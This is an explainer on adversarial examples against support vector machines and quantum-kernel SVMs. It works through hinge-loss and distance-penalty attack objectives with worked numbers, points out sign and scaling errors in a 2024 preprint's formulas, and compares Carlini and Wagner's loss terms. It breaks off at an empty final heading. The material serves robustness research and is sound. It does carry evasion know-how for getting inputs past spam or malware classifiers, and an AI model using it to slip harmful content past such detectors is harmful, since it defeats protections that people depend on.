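# Hinge-Loss and Distance-Penalty Objectives for Adversarial Examples Against Support Vector Machines

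## What is an adversarial example against a support vector machine?

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into two classes. It computes a decision function f for each input, and the sign of the result gives the class, +1 or −1. Training looks for the f that leaves the widest gap between the classes. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) lists SVMs among the most popular classifiers for spam filtering, intrusion detection and malware detection, where many inputs come from people who want the classifier to make mistakes.

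An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the classifier labels it differently from the original. One way to find one is to minimise a sum of two terms, one that falls as the input moves towards the wrong class and one that grows with the size of the change. *Quantum Adversarial Learning for Kernel Methods* (Montalbano and Banchi, 2024) attacks SVMs this way. The sum is a substitute for a geometric problem that is simpler to state, finding the shortest change that flips the label.

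Attacks of this kind predate the current interest in neural networks. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace them to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by changing a few words. Classifiers with curved boundaries can be attacked too, by following the gradient of f, which gives the direction in which to change the input. Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked SVMs this way in 2013, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (online since 2017). For some years it had seemed plausible that curved boundaries made classifiers safer. Also in 2013, Šrndić and Laskov could get only 0.025% of their malicious PDF files past an SVM with a curved boundary. They guessed that its nonlinear transformation was too hard to invert, but the gradient attack doesn't require inverting it.

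Researchers still study the adversarial robustness of SVMs in 2026, partly for theoretical reasons. In certain regimes a neural network behaves approximately like a kernel machine, the family that includes SVMs. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, cite the renewed interest this has brought, then measure how well such models withstand attack. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) analyses the training of robust classifiers with the help of an SVM that must stay correct under worst-case changes to its training points. Montalbano and Banchi approach the subject from quantum computing, where a quantum circuit can supply part of the classifier.

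### The decision function and the margin

In the simplest SVM the decision function is

f(x) = w·x + b,

where x is the input written as a list of numbers, w is a weight vector of the same length and b is an offset. The decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more. The vector w is perpendicular to it, and a point x lies at distance |f(x)|/‖w‖ from it.

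If w = (3, 4) and b = −5, then ‖w‖ = 5. The input x = (2, 1) has f(x) = 6 + 4 − 5 = 5, so its label is y = +1 and its distance to the boundary is D = 5/5 = 1. Doubling both w and b doubles f(x) to 10 without changing the boundary or any label. D is still 1 because f(x) is divided by ‖w‖, which also doubles to 10.

Many hyperplanes may separate the same training data. The SVM takes the one whose distance to the nearest training point, the margin, is greatest, since a wide margin generally reduces errors on new data. If the scale of w is such that the nearest points have y f(x) = 1, the margin equals 1/‖w‖, and a wide margin means a short w. Real data seldom separate cleanly, so training tolerates some violations at a price. The user guide for the software library scikit-learn, scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines*, writes the problem as

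minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i f(x_i)),

with the sum running over the training points x_i and their labels y_i. The expression max(0, 1 − y f(x)) is the training hinge. It is zero for a point on the correct side at or beyond the margin, and it rises in a straight line as the point moves inwards and then across. The constant C sets the price of violations. In the running example the margin is 0.2, so x lies five margins out and its training hinge is zero.

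A training point with zero hinge loss lies at least 1/‖w‖ from a linear decision boundary, so an attack must move it at least that far to change its predicted label. This guarantee does not extend to new inputs, which can lie at any distance from the boundary.

### Kernels

For many data sets, no flat boundary works well in the input space, the space of the raw data. Cortes and Vapnik (1995) therefore use a fixed nonlinear function φ to map each input into another space, the feature space, and put the flat boundary there. They note in *Support-Vector Networks* that polynomials of degree 4 or 5 in 200 input dimensions may require a feature space with a billion dimensions.

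The way round this is a kernel, a function k(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z) that gives the inner product of two mapped inputs without computing either mapping. In feature space the weight vector of a trained SVM is a combination of mapped training points, w = Σ α_i y_i φ(x_i), and so

f(x) = Σ α_i y_i k(x, x_i) + b.

Training sets each coefficient α_i between 0 and C. The points with nonzero coefficients are the support vectors, and they all lie on the margin or on the wrong side of it. Anyone who has the support vectors, their coefficients and b can compute f exactly. In Montalbano and Banchi's version, a quantum circuit evaluates k over a feature space whose dimension grows exponentially with the number of qubits, and the rest of the SVM is classical.

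A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²). It equals 1 when the two inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate, faster for larger γ. Under this kernel the gradient of the decision function is

∇f(x) = −2γ Σ α_i y_i exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²)(x − x_i).

The gradient of f at x is a sum of terms, one for each support vector. Each term points from x towards its support vector if that vector has class +1, and away from it if it has class −1. An attacker who starts from an input of class +1 moves against the gradient to lower f. A term is largest when its support vector is at distance 1/√(2γ) from x and shrinks very quickly beyond that, so the gradient is close to zero far from all the support vectors. This doesn't happen with a linear SVM, because its gradient is w everywhere.

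### The shortest perturbation

Suppose the attacker knows the trained model and can compute f and its gradient, which makes this a white-box attack. The attacker cannot touch the training data and can only replace a correctly labelled input x by x' = x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. The minimum-norm problem is then

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to sign f(x + δ) ≠ sign f(x).

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calls the length of the best δ the robustness of the classifier at x, and *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations* (Su, Li and Cui, 2022) poses the same problem for linear SVMs. Here ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length. Other distances are more natural in other fields, such as the number of altered words in spam filtering. Either way, the distance is a proxy for what the attacker cares about, which is that the email still sells something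 or that a person would still see the original object in the picture. A short δ makes this likely but does not ensure it.

For a linear SVM the problem has an exact answer. Let f(x) be positive. Since f(x + δ) = f(x) + w·δ, reaching the boundary requires w·δ = −f(x), and crossing it requires something lower still. The inner product w·δ can never be more negative than −‖w‖‖δ‖, so ‖δ‖ must be at least f(x)/‖w‖, which is D. Only a δ that points straight against w attains this length:

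δ = −f(x) w/‖w‖².

The same formula holds when f(x) is negative, and the step then points in the opposite direction. In both cases, the step takes x to its perpendicular projection on the boundary. In the running example, δ = −5 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1, and the nearest boundary point is (1.4, 0.2).

A change of length 1 is large relative to coordinates of 2 and 1, but when spread evenly over an image of 784 pixels, each scaled from 0 to 1, it changes each pixel by only about 0.036.

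The formula moves a point exactly onto the boundary, where f = 0. Under Montalbano and Banchi's convention, such a point still belongs to class +1, so (1.4, 0.2) is not misclassified. To cross the boundary, Su and colleagues replace |f(x)| with |f(x)| + ε for some small ε > 0, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the finished perturbation by 1.02, which here gives (1.388, 0.184) and f = −0.1. Montalbano and Banchi print the linear formula with |f(x)| instead of f(x), which is correct only on the positive side. From the origin, where f = −5, their expression leads to (−0.6, −0.8) and f = −10, deeper into the original class. Their iterative rule includes a factor y that corrects the sign.

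### Why the formula fails for a kernel SVM

In feature space a kernel SVM is still linear, and it is tempting to apply the formula there. A small example shows what goes wrong. Train an SVM with the kernel k(x, z) = (x·z)² on three points: (√2, 0) and (0, √2) in class +1, and the origin in class −1. The widest-margin solution works out as

f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1,

where x₁ and x₂ are the two coordinates of x. The boundary in input space is the unit circle. This kernel corresponds to φ(x) = (x₁², √2 x₁x₂, x₂²), and in that three-dimensional feature space the boundary is a flat plane with w = (1, 0, 1).

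If the attack starts at x = (2, 0), then f(x) = 3 and φ(x) = (4, 0, 0). Projecting φ(x) onto the plane gives (2.5, 0, −1.5). No real input maps to this point, because its last coordinate would have to equal x₂², which can't be negative. The distance from φ(x) to the projection, about 2.12, also doesn't show how far x must move to reach the circle, whose nearest point is (1, 0), at distance 1.

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) uses this gap for defense. Its method trains against perturbations of φ(x) itself, for which the worst case can be solved exactly, and the paper identifies conditions under which the resulting objective is an upper bound on the objective for perturbed inputs. An attacker cannot perturb φ(x) directly, because the classifier accepts only inputs x.

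The remaining option is to use the local slope in input space. Montalbano and Banchi, like Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues before them, replace w in the formula with ∇f(x), which treats the curved boundary as flat near the current point. For x = (2, 0), the gradient is (4, 0) and the step leads to (1.25, 0), where f is still 0.5625. The label has not changed, so the attacker must repeat the step from the new point. Even when a repeated step crosses the boundary, it may not cross it at the nearest point. Yadav and colleagues say the non-convex shape of these boundaries makes it hard to certify that no shorter perturbation exists.

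### Three ways to pose the attack

Without a formula, the attacker must search for an adversarial example, and the search needs a stated goal. Chan (2020) sets out three possible goals in *Adversarial Attack*, a lecture at Purdue University. For a two-class SVM, they reduce to the following.

| Goal | Problem | What the attacker must set |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest perturbation | minimise ‖δ‖ subject to y f(x + δ) ≤ 0 | nothing |
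| Greatest loss within a distance | minimise y f(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ d_max | the distance d_max |
| Weighted sum | minimise ‖δ‖ + λ y f(x + δ) | the weight λ |

Biggio and colleagues used the distance-limited version in 2013. They argued that an input that barely crosses the boundary is easy to stop, since the defender can shift the threshold slightly, and that a sensible attacker pushes as far into the wrong class as the limit allows. In the running example, a limit of d_max = 2 leads to (0.8, −0.6), where f = −5, which is as far from the boundary as the original input but on the wrong side. A limit of 0.5 leads to (1.7, 0.6), where f = 2.5, so the attack fails. Biggio and Roli accept the shortest perturbation as a measure of a classifier's sensitivity, but they recommend the distance-limited attack for judging its security.

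Chan adds that, with suitable settings, all three problems give the same optimal value, but this depends on the shape of the two terms in the weighted sum. If the running example's x moves a distance t straight towards the boundary, the sum is t + λ(5 − 5t). For λ below 0.2, the minimum is at t = 0. For λ above 0.2, the sum falls without limit as t grows, and at exactly 0.2 every t gives the same sum. No λ therefore makes t = 1, the boundary, the unique minimum. If the distance is squared, the sum becomes t² + λ(5 − 5t), which has its minimum at t = 2.5λ, so λ = 0.4 gives t = 1.

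Whether a weighted sum can exactly replace the distance-limited problem also depends on the shape of the decision function f. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) seeks the shortest perturbation that gives an image a chosen label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. It then minimizes a weighted sum of the perturbation's length and the loss instead, and searches over the weight. The paper notes that this replacement would be exact for a convex loss but is only an approximation for neural networks, which are not convex in general. The decision function of an RBF SVM is not convex in its input either, so there can be distance limits for which no weight makes minimizing the sum solve the distance-limited problem.

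## What does the combined objective ask for?

Montalbano and Banchi give their weighted sum in an appendix, as an alternative to the gradient steps in the main part of the paper. The attacker keeps the original input x and its label y fixed and looks for the x' that minimises

g(x') = [max(0, κ + y f(x')/‖w‖)]^p + μ‖x' − x‖².

The expression in square brackets is the attack hinge. The ratio f(x')/‖w‖ is the signed distance of φ(x') from the decision plane in feature space, and multiplying it by y makes it positive on the side where the original input lies. The depth of x' is the negative of that product, −y f(x')/‖w‖. The hinge equals κ minus the depth, or zero once the depth is κ or more. On the boundary the hinge equals κ, so the attack succeeds once the hinge drops below κ, even if it doesn't reach zero. Montalbano and Banchi set the target depth κ to 1. The exponent p changes how much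 a large hinge value counts relative to a small one, and the distance weight μ sets how heavily the objective penalizes distance from x.

For the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the input (2, 1) lies at distance 1 from the boundary. With κ = 1, p = 1 and μ = 0.25, moving the input straight towards and past the boundary gives these values.

| x' | Depth | Attack hinge | μ‖x' − x‖² | Sum |
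|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1.4, 0.2) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.2, −1.4) | 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The minimum is at (0.8, −0.6). Beyond that point the hinge loss cannot decrease, so moving farther only adds distance. Other weights move the minimum, sometimes to a point on the original side of the boundary.

### Kernel values instead of gradients

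The gradient steps in the main part of the paper need ∇f, and therefore the gradient of the kernel. Montalbano and Banchi propose g for general quantum kernels, where the attacker may not have that gradient. To evaluate g, the attacker needs f(x'), which is a weighted sum of kernel values between x' and the support vectors, and ‖w‖. The expansion of w in mapped training points, which *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines* (2022) also uses, gives

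‖w‖² = Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j y_i y_j k(x_i, x_j).

This contains only kernel values too, and since x' does not appear in it, the attacker computes it once.

In a quantum kernel, the feature vectors come from the states of qubits. A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a combination of the states |0⟩ and |1⟩, and the weights in the combination determine the probability of measuring 0 or 1 (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2026). A circuit uses the coordinates of an input x as rotation angles to turn a fixed starting state into a state |φ(x)⟩. The kernel is the squared overlap, or fidelity, of two such states, k(x, z) = |⟨φ(z)|φ(x)⟩|². It equals 1 if the states are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, if a single qubit encodes the number x as cos x |0⟩ + sin x |1⟩, then k(x, z) = cos²(x − z). To estimate k(x, z), a quantum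 computer repeatedly runs the circuit for x followed by the circuit for z in reverse, and the estimate is the fraction of runs in which all the qubits read 0.

For many circuits the gradient is available after all. If the circuit consists of standard rotation gates, the parameter-shift rule expresses each component of the gradient as a difference of kernel values:

∂f/∂x_ℓ = Σ α_i y_i [k(x_i, x + π_ℓ) − k(x_i, x − π_ℓ)],

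where π_ℓ shifts the ℓ-th coordinate by π/4 and leaves the others alone. This is exact. For the one-qubit kernel with u = x − z, the difference cos²(u + π/4) − cos²(u − π/4) equals −sin 2u, the derivative of cos² u. Other gates need more elaborate versions of the rule.

A gradient from this rule takes two kernel values per support vector for every coordinate. The smaller of Montalbano and Banchi's two circuits encodes 80 coordinates, so one gradient takes 160 times as many kernel values as one value of f. They computed a single value of f on an IBM quantum processor, which took 541 kernel values with 1,024 runs each, and about 8 minutes. At that rate, a gradient would take about 21 hours. The combined objective may still not reduce the total number of kernel values an attack needs, since a search that uses only function values may need many more steps in 80 dimensions. Montalbano and Banchi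 do not claim that it does. They propose it because it works without any knowledge of the kernel's gradient.

The preprint names no optimiser for g. Montalbano and Banchi compared SPSA and COBYLA for a different task, tuning the circuits' adjustable parameters, and found that SPSA fluctuated less. SPSA estimates a slope from function values at randomly shifted points, and COBYLA also works from function values. Either could in principle minimise g, but on real hardware those values would be noisy. With 1,024 runs, the standard error of a single kernel value can be as large as 0.016, and f adds up many kernel values.

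Larger circuits can make the noise a more serious obstacle. *Exponential concentration in quantum kernel methods* shows that, under certain conditions, the kernel values of different inputs concentrate exponentially around one fixed value as the number of qubits grows, so a feasible number of measurements can no longer distinguish them. Montalbano and Banchi expect this to help attackers, because f would be close to zero for many inputs and a short step could change the label. But an attacker who relies on measured values of g would have trouble finding that step, because the hinge would look almost the same in every direction.

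### The sign and the scale of the hinge

Montalbano and Banchi's 2024 preprint, which they published in *Quantum Machine Intelligence* in 2025, prints the hinge with a minus sign:

max(0, 1 − y f(x')/‖w‖).

If y is the true label, this expression is zero when x' is on the correct side of the plane and at least 1 from it. The accompanying text instead describes a term that is zero when the feature vector is at least 1 from the plane on the opposite side from the original. In the linear example above, the printed hinge and the distance term are both zero at the original input, (2, 1), so minimising their sum leaves the input unchanged. Starting closer to the boundary would not help the attack either, because minimising the printed hinge pushes the input deeper into its own class.

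The printed formula matches the description if y is the label the attacker wants. With two classes, that label is the negative of the true label, so rewriting the formula in terms of the true label changes the minus sign to a plus.

The main part of the paper confirms that the attack should push in this direction. There, Montalbano and Banchi take the training hinge with the true label and *maximise* it, minus a distance penalty ‖δ‖²/(2η), where η is a positive constant. This is the usual way to pose an attack with the true label. PennyLane, a software library for quantum machine learning, has a tutorial that defines an untargeted attack as maximising the loss of the true class. For a linear classifier, *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) derives the attack that maximises the training hinge within a distance limit, and the derivation comes down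 to minimising y w·δ. With the plus sign, the appendix objective does the same. For p = 1, and as long as both hinges are positive, minimising it is equivalent to solving the problem in the main part with

μ = 1/(2η‖w‖),

since the two sums then differ only by a constant and a positive factor.

The preprint is also inconsistent about the denominator. It first divides by √⟨w, w⟩, which is ‖w‖, then by ‖w‖² in the next line, and by ‖w‖ in the full objective. The preprint describes the quantity as a distance, and only dividing by ‖w‖ gives one. In the linear example, dividing by ‖w‖² gives 0.2 instead of the correct distance of 1. Doubling w and b would change this to 0.1, even though it does not move the boundary. With ‖w‖² in the denominator, an input would have to reach a depth of ‖w‖, here 5, before the hinge became zero.

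### Two terms in two spaces

The hinge term measures depth in feature space, while the second term measures squared distance in input space. Because their units differ, μ both converts between them and sets how heavily the attacker penalizes a large change.

A value of μ, such as 0.5 or 2, means little without the scale of the data. Suppose someone trains an RBF classifier on images with pixel values from 0 to 1, then switches to values from 0 to 255. If they also divide the kernel parameter γ by 255², every kernel value stays the same, and so do the trained classifier and all the depths. But the squared distances are 65,025 times larger, so the attacker must divide μ by 65,025 to get the same adversarial image.

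How strict a target depth is depends on the scale of the kernel. Multiplying a kernel by 4 doubles the length of every feature vector. If C is divided by 4 at the same time, training produces the same decision function f, but ‖w‖ is half as large, so every depth doubles. A target depth of 1 is then half as large relative to the data in feature space. The exponent p also affects the choice of weight, because the hinge term has units of feature-space length to the power p. A weight that works for p = 1 may not work for p = 3, the value used for the adversarial images in Montalbano and Banchi's appendix.

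Depth is also a poor guide to how far an input has to move, as the classifier with the circular boundary showed. Its decision function, f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1, has a minimum of −1, at the centre of the circle. Since ‖w‖ = √2, the greatest depth inside the circle is 1/√2, about 0.71, so the attack hinge with κ = 1 never falls below 0.29, however far the input moves.

### Why a depth of 1 is hard to reach

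The same difficulty arises with more common kernels. An RBF kernel has k(x, x) = 1 for every x, and so does a quantum fidelity kernel, because a state overlaps completely with itself. Since k(x, x) = ‖φ(x)‖², all feature vectors have length 1 and lie on a sphere of radius 1 around the origin. The signed distance of a feature vector from the decision plane is

f(x)/‖w‖ = (w/‖w‖)·φ(x) + b/‖w‖.

The first term on the right is the inner product of two vectors of length 1, so it lies between −1 and 1. With s = b/‖w‖, the greatest possible depth is 1 + s on the +1 side of the plane and 1 − s on the −1 side. These add up to 2 for any classifier, so at most one can exceed 1. If s = 0.2, for example, an input of class +1 can get no deeper than 0.8 into the other class, so its attack hinge is at least 0.2. If s = 0, the plane cuts the sphere in half, and only the point farthest from the plane on each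 side has depth 1.

Those limits assume that inputs can land anywhere on the sphere, which they can't. RBF and fidelity kernels are never negative, so no two feature vectors form an angle of more than 90 degrees. Their squared distance is

‖φ(x) − φ(z)‖² = 2 − 2k(x, z),

which is at most 2. Two inputs on opposite sides of the plane are at least as far apart as the sum of their distances from it, and that sum therefore cannot exceed √2, about 1.41. If the original input lies 0.5 from the plane, no adversarial example can be deeper than 0.91. A depth of 1 is possible only if every input of the original class lies within 0.41 of the plane.

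A small RBF classifier shows how the hinge behaves under these limits. Its inputs are single numbers, with one training point at 1 in class +1 and one at −1 in class −1, and γ = 0.5. If C is large enough for the SVM to separate the points fully, then b = 0, the boundary is at 0 and ‖w‖ is about 1.52. The attack starts from x = 1. The table also includes a hinge on the raw decision function, max(0, 1 + y f(x')), without dividing by ‖w‖.

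| x' | Depth | Attack hinge, κ = 1 | Hinge on raw f | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.66 | 1.66 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0 | 4 |
| −1.2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 | 4.84 |
| −3 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 16 |

The greatest depth is 0.68, at about −1.2. Farther out, the influence of both training points fades and the hinge rises again. The hinge is never zero, so it keeps falling as the point moves past the boundary and the opposite training point, until it reaches −1.2. The distance term stops the search earlier. In effect, the attacker seeks as much depth as the distance penalty, weighted by μ, allows. This resembles the distance-limited attack that Biggio and colleagues preferred, with μ in place of a fixed limit.

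When the hinge cannot reach zero, taking the maximum with zero has no effect. For p = 1, the objective is then κ + y f(x')/‖w‖ + μ‖x' − x‖², so raising κ adds the same constant everywhere and does not change which x' minimizes it. For other exponents, κ still matters because it is added before the hinge is raised to the power p.

The hinge on raw f has a target that inputs can reach. It becomes zero at the opposite margin, where y f(x') = −1, at a depth of 1/‖w‖. In the example this depth is 0.66, exactly where the training point at −1 lies. Any training point of the other class on or beyond its own margin meets this target. The raw hinge equals ‖w‖ times the attack hinge with κ = 1/‖w‖, so an attacker can get the same effect within Montalbano and Banchi's formula by replacing κ = 1 with the margin and adjusting μ for the factor ‖w‖^p.

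If the features have unit length, the kernel is nonnegative, and each class has a training point on or beyond its margin, this target is always nearer than theirs. Two such points, one from each class, are at least 2/‖w‖ and at most √2 apart in feature space, so the margin, 1/‖w‖, is at most 0.71.

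## Why use a hinge to measure misclassification?

The most direct measure of misclassification is 1 if the label has flipped and 0 if it has not. This measure cannot guide a search, because it is constant everywhere except at the boundary, where it jumps. The attacker needs a substitute that changes gradually as x' approaches the boundary. Montalbano and Banchi say that infinitely many functions would work and offer the hinge as one of them, without comparing it with others.

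### The candidates side by side

The table shows the effect of moving the input x = (2, 1) straight towards and then past the boundary of the linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The number in brackets is the slope, which is how much the term improves for the attacker per unit of further movement. A negative slope means the term gets worse.

| Term | Attacker's aim | Start, f = 5 | Boundary, f = 0 | Depth 1, f = −5 | Depth 2, f = −10 |
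|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw decision function, y f | minimise | 5 (5) | 0 (5) | −5 (5) | −10 (5) |
| Training hinge, max(0, 1 − y f) | maximise | 0 (0) | 1 (5) | 6 (5) | 11 (5) |
| Logistic loss, true label, log(1 + exp(−y f)) | maximise | 0.007 (0.03) | 0.69 (2.5) | 5.01 (4.97) | 10.00 (5.00) |
| Logistic loss, wrong label, log(1 + exp(y f)) | minimise | 5.01 (4.97) | 0.69 (2.5) | 0.007 (0.03) | 0.00 (0.00) |
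| Squared gap from a score of −5, (f + 5)² | minimise | 100 (100) | 25 (50) | 0 (0) | 25 (−50) |
| Attack hinge with κ = 1 | minimise | 2 (1) | 1 (1) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The attack hinge has a corner at depth 1, and the table gives its slope just beyond the corner.

The raw decision function has the same slope everywhere, so a search can start from any point, but only the distance term stops it. In the earlier sum of squared distance and λ y f, raising λ from 0.4 to 4 moves the minimum from the boundary to nine units past it. With the hinge, the minimum lies no deeper than κ past the boundary, however little weight the distance term has, so an attacker can choose a large λ without overshooting further than that.

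The squared gap also has a target, but it penalises a point for overshooting it as much as for falling short. The logistic loss for the wrong label behaves like a hinge with a rounded corner. Its slope decreases gradually around the boundary and never reaches zero.

At every point, the slopes of the two logistic rows add up to 5, the slope of the raw decision function. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) notes the same identity for neural networks, where the difference between two class scores combines the loss of the true class with that of the wrong one. The true-label loss is almost flat at the start, when the attacker most needs a direction. The wrong-label loss becomes almost flat after the attack succeeds, when the slope no longer matters.

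### Maximising the training hinge

The training hinge is completely flat at the start. This creates a problem for the formula in the main part of Montalbano and Banchi's paper, which maximises

max(0, 1 − y f(x + δ)) − ‖δ‖²/(2η).

The paper approximates the loss as linear near x and obtains the step δ = −η y ∇f(x), at which the gradients of the hinge, −y ∇f, and the penalty, −δ/η, sum to zero. But the hinge has that gradient only where y f < 1. Where y f > 1, its gradient is zero, so the same calculation gives δ = 0. The paper says the hinge loss is smooth away from the decision boundary, but the loss has its corner at the margin, where y f = 1.

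Many inputs lie on the flat part. Every training point that is not a support vector has y f of at least 1, and so does any new input that the SVM classifies correctly and that lies outside the margin.

In the running example, moving a distance t towards the boundary gives the objective max(0, 5t − 4) − t²/(2η). Up to t = 0.8 only the penalty changes, so x is a local maximum for any η, and a gradient search that starts at x stays there. Beyond that distance the hinge is positive, and a second local maximum can appear at δ = −η y w, which has length 5η.

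| η | Length of δ | f(x + δ) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −1.75 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | −1.25 | −0.875 |
| 0.32 | 1.6 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 2 | −5 | 1 |

This maximum exists when η exceeds 0.16, and the perturbation there flips the label when η exceeds 0.2. It scores higher than no perturbation, which scores 0, only when η exceeds 0.32. At η = 0.25, for example, the perturbation flips the label but scores below 0. Even a perfect search for the highest value would never return a successful perturbation shorter than 1.6, although a length just over 1 is enough to flip the label.

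The attack hinge avoids this problem. In the running example, η = 0.25 corresponds to a distance weight of μ = 0.4, and the attack hinge plus 0.4‖δ‖² has its minimum at the same point, 1.25 from x. The sum falls steadily from 2 at x to 1.375 at that point, so a gradient search finds the minimum.

Montalbano and Banchi's attack works because their program repeatedly takes the step −η y ∇f without checking whether y f is below 1. This is gradient descent on the raw decision function and doesn't use the training hinge.

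### Upper and lower bounds

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) makes a more general argument against attacking with a training loss. In training, the hinge and the cross-entropy loss (the logistic loss extended to many classes) serve as upper bounds on the classification error. A defender can limit the error by lowering such a bound, but an attacker who raises it may leave the error at zero.

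With any large number of classes, maximising cross-entropy can lead an attacker to choose a perturbation that fails over one that succeeds. Suppose there are ten classes, and one perturbation gives the true class a probability of 0.11, one other class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The classifier is still right, and the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the true class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. The classifier is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.71, so the attacker picks the first perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example in which the perturbation that maximises cross-entropy, (0, 0.8), leaves the label unchanged, while one of the same length along the diagonal changes it.

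Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker maximise the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. An adversarial example exists within the distance limit exactly when the maximum is positive. For a two-class SVM, this difference is −y f, where y is the true label (±1) and f is the raw decision function.

With two classes and a hard distance limit, the choice of loss matters much less. Logistic loss rises whenever y f falls, so maximising it and minimising y f lead to the same perturbation. For linear classifiers, *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (2021) uses the fact that the worst perturbation has an exact solution. Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, write the highest training hinge within a distance d_max of x as

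max(0, 1 − y f(x) + d_max‖w‖).

For the running example with d_max = 2, the formula gives 6, the value in the table at depth 1. It needs no gradient, so it still works in the flat region. For an RBF kernel, Wu and colleagues let the feature vector move freely within a radius of √(2 − 2 exp(−γ d_max²)), which covers every feature vector the attacker could reach. This again gives a defender an upper bound on the loss but no input for an attacker to submit.

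The flat start is therefore a problem when the attacker searches by gradient or replaces the distance limit with a penalty. Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, fix this by reflecting the loss about the origin, which turns an upper bound on the error into a lower bound, and having the attacker maximise that lower bound. They prove that the gradient attack then converges for two-layer networks. Reflecting the training hinge gives −max(0, 1 + y f), and maximising this is the same as minimising the hinge on raw f, whose target is the opposite margin.

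### Carlini and Wagner's seven functions

An early experimental comparison of misclassification terms used neural networks. A network with several classes computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) wanted to break defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They minimised the size of the perturbation plus c times a misclassification term, and tried seven such terms.

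The attacks were targeted, so each image had to be classified as one particular wrong class. Carlini and Wagner ran each term on 1,000 random instances, searched for a suitable c, and allowed 10,000 gradient steps for every value of c. They also varied how they kept pixels between 0 and 1. The results below are for handwritten digits, with the pixel-constraint method they later used in their main attack.

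| Misclassification term | Mean distance, random target | Success | Mean distance, hardest target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 | 100% |
| Hinge on difference of probabilities | 3.22 | 44% | 2.93 | 18% |
| Smoothed hinge on difference of probabilities | 3.47 | 44% | 3.09 | 17% |
| Hinge on target's probability, zero from 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% | 3.55 | 24% |
| Logarithm of target's probability | 3.58 | 100% | 6.42 | 100% |
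| Hinge on difference of logits | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 | 100% |
| Smoothed hinge on difference of logits | 3.53 | 100% | 6.20 | 100% |

The mean distances count only successful attacks, so the low figures for the terms that often failed come from the easier cases. Among the terms that always succeeded, the hinge on logits needed the smallest changes and cross-entropy the largest. For a random target, the changes with cross-entropy were about 25% larger than with the hinge. Earlier papers had mostly recommended cross-entropy. The ranking was the same on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

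Carlini and Wagner explain the result by noting that a fixed c works well only if the misclassification term and the distance keep roughly the same relative importance throughout the search. They found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the line from an original image to its adversarial version, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. They measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the adversarial one. A c large enough to get the search moving is therefore hundreds of thousands of times too large later on, and the search then follows whichever direction lowers the misclassification term fastest, with little influence from the distance term.

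This explanation fits the terms built on bare probabilities. Whether it fits cross-entropy depends on the label. The paper prints that term as 1 minus the loss of the target class, and minimising this would drive the image away from the target. The accompanying text defines the loss for the correct class instead, which makes sense of the minus sign and does give a flat start. The loss of the target class would slope from the beginning, like the wrong-label row in the first table. (The formula for the logarithm must also be a misprint, since it takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive.)

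The experiment is stronger evidence for using logits than for using a hinge. A hinge on probabilities failed on more than half of the random targets, while smoothing the corner of the hinge on logits made the perturbations only 2% longer. An attack on an SVM already gets most of this benefit because f is a raw score that no softmax has flattened.

Carlini and Wagner's final attack uses the logit difference with a lower limit of −κ. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library, instead adds κ to the difference inside the hinge, which makes the lower limit zero. The two versions differ only by the constant κ, so the same inputs minimize both. With two classes and the score divided by ‖w‖, the library's version becomes the attack hinge.

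### What later work changed

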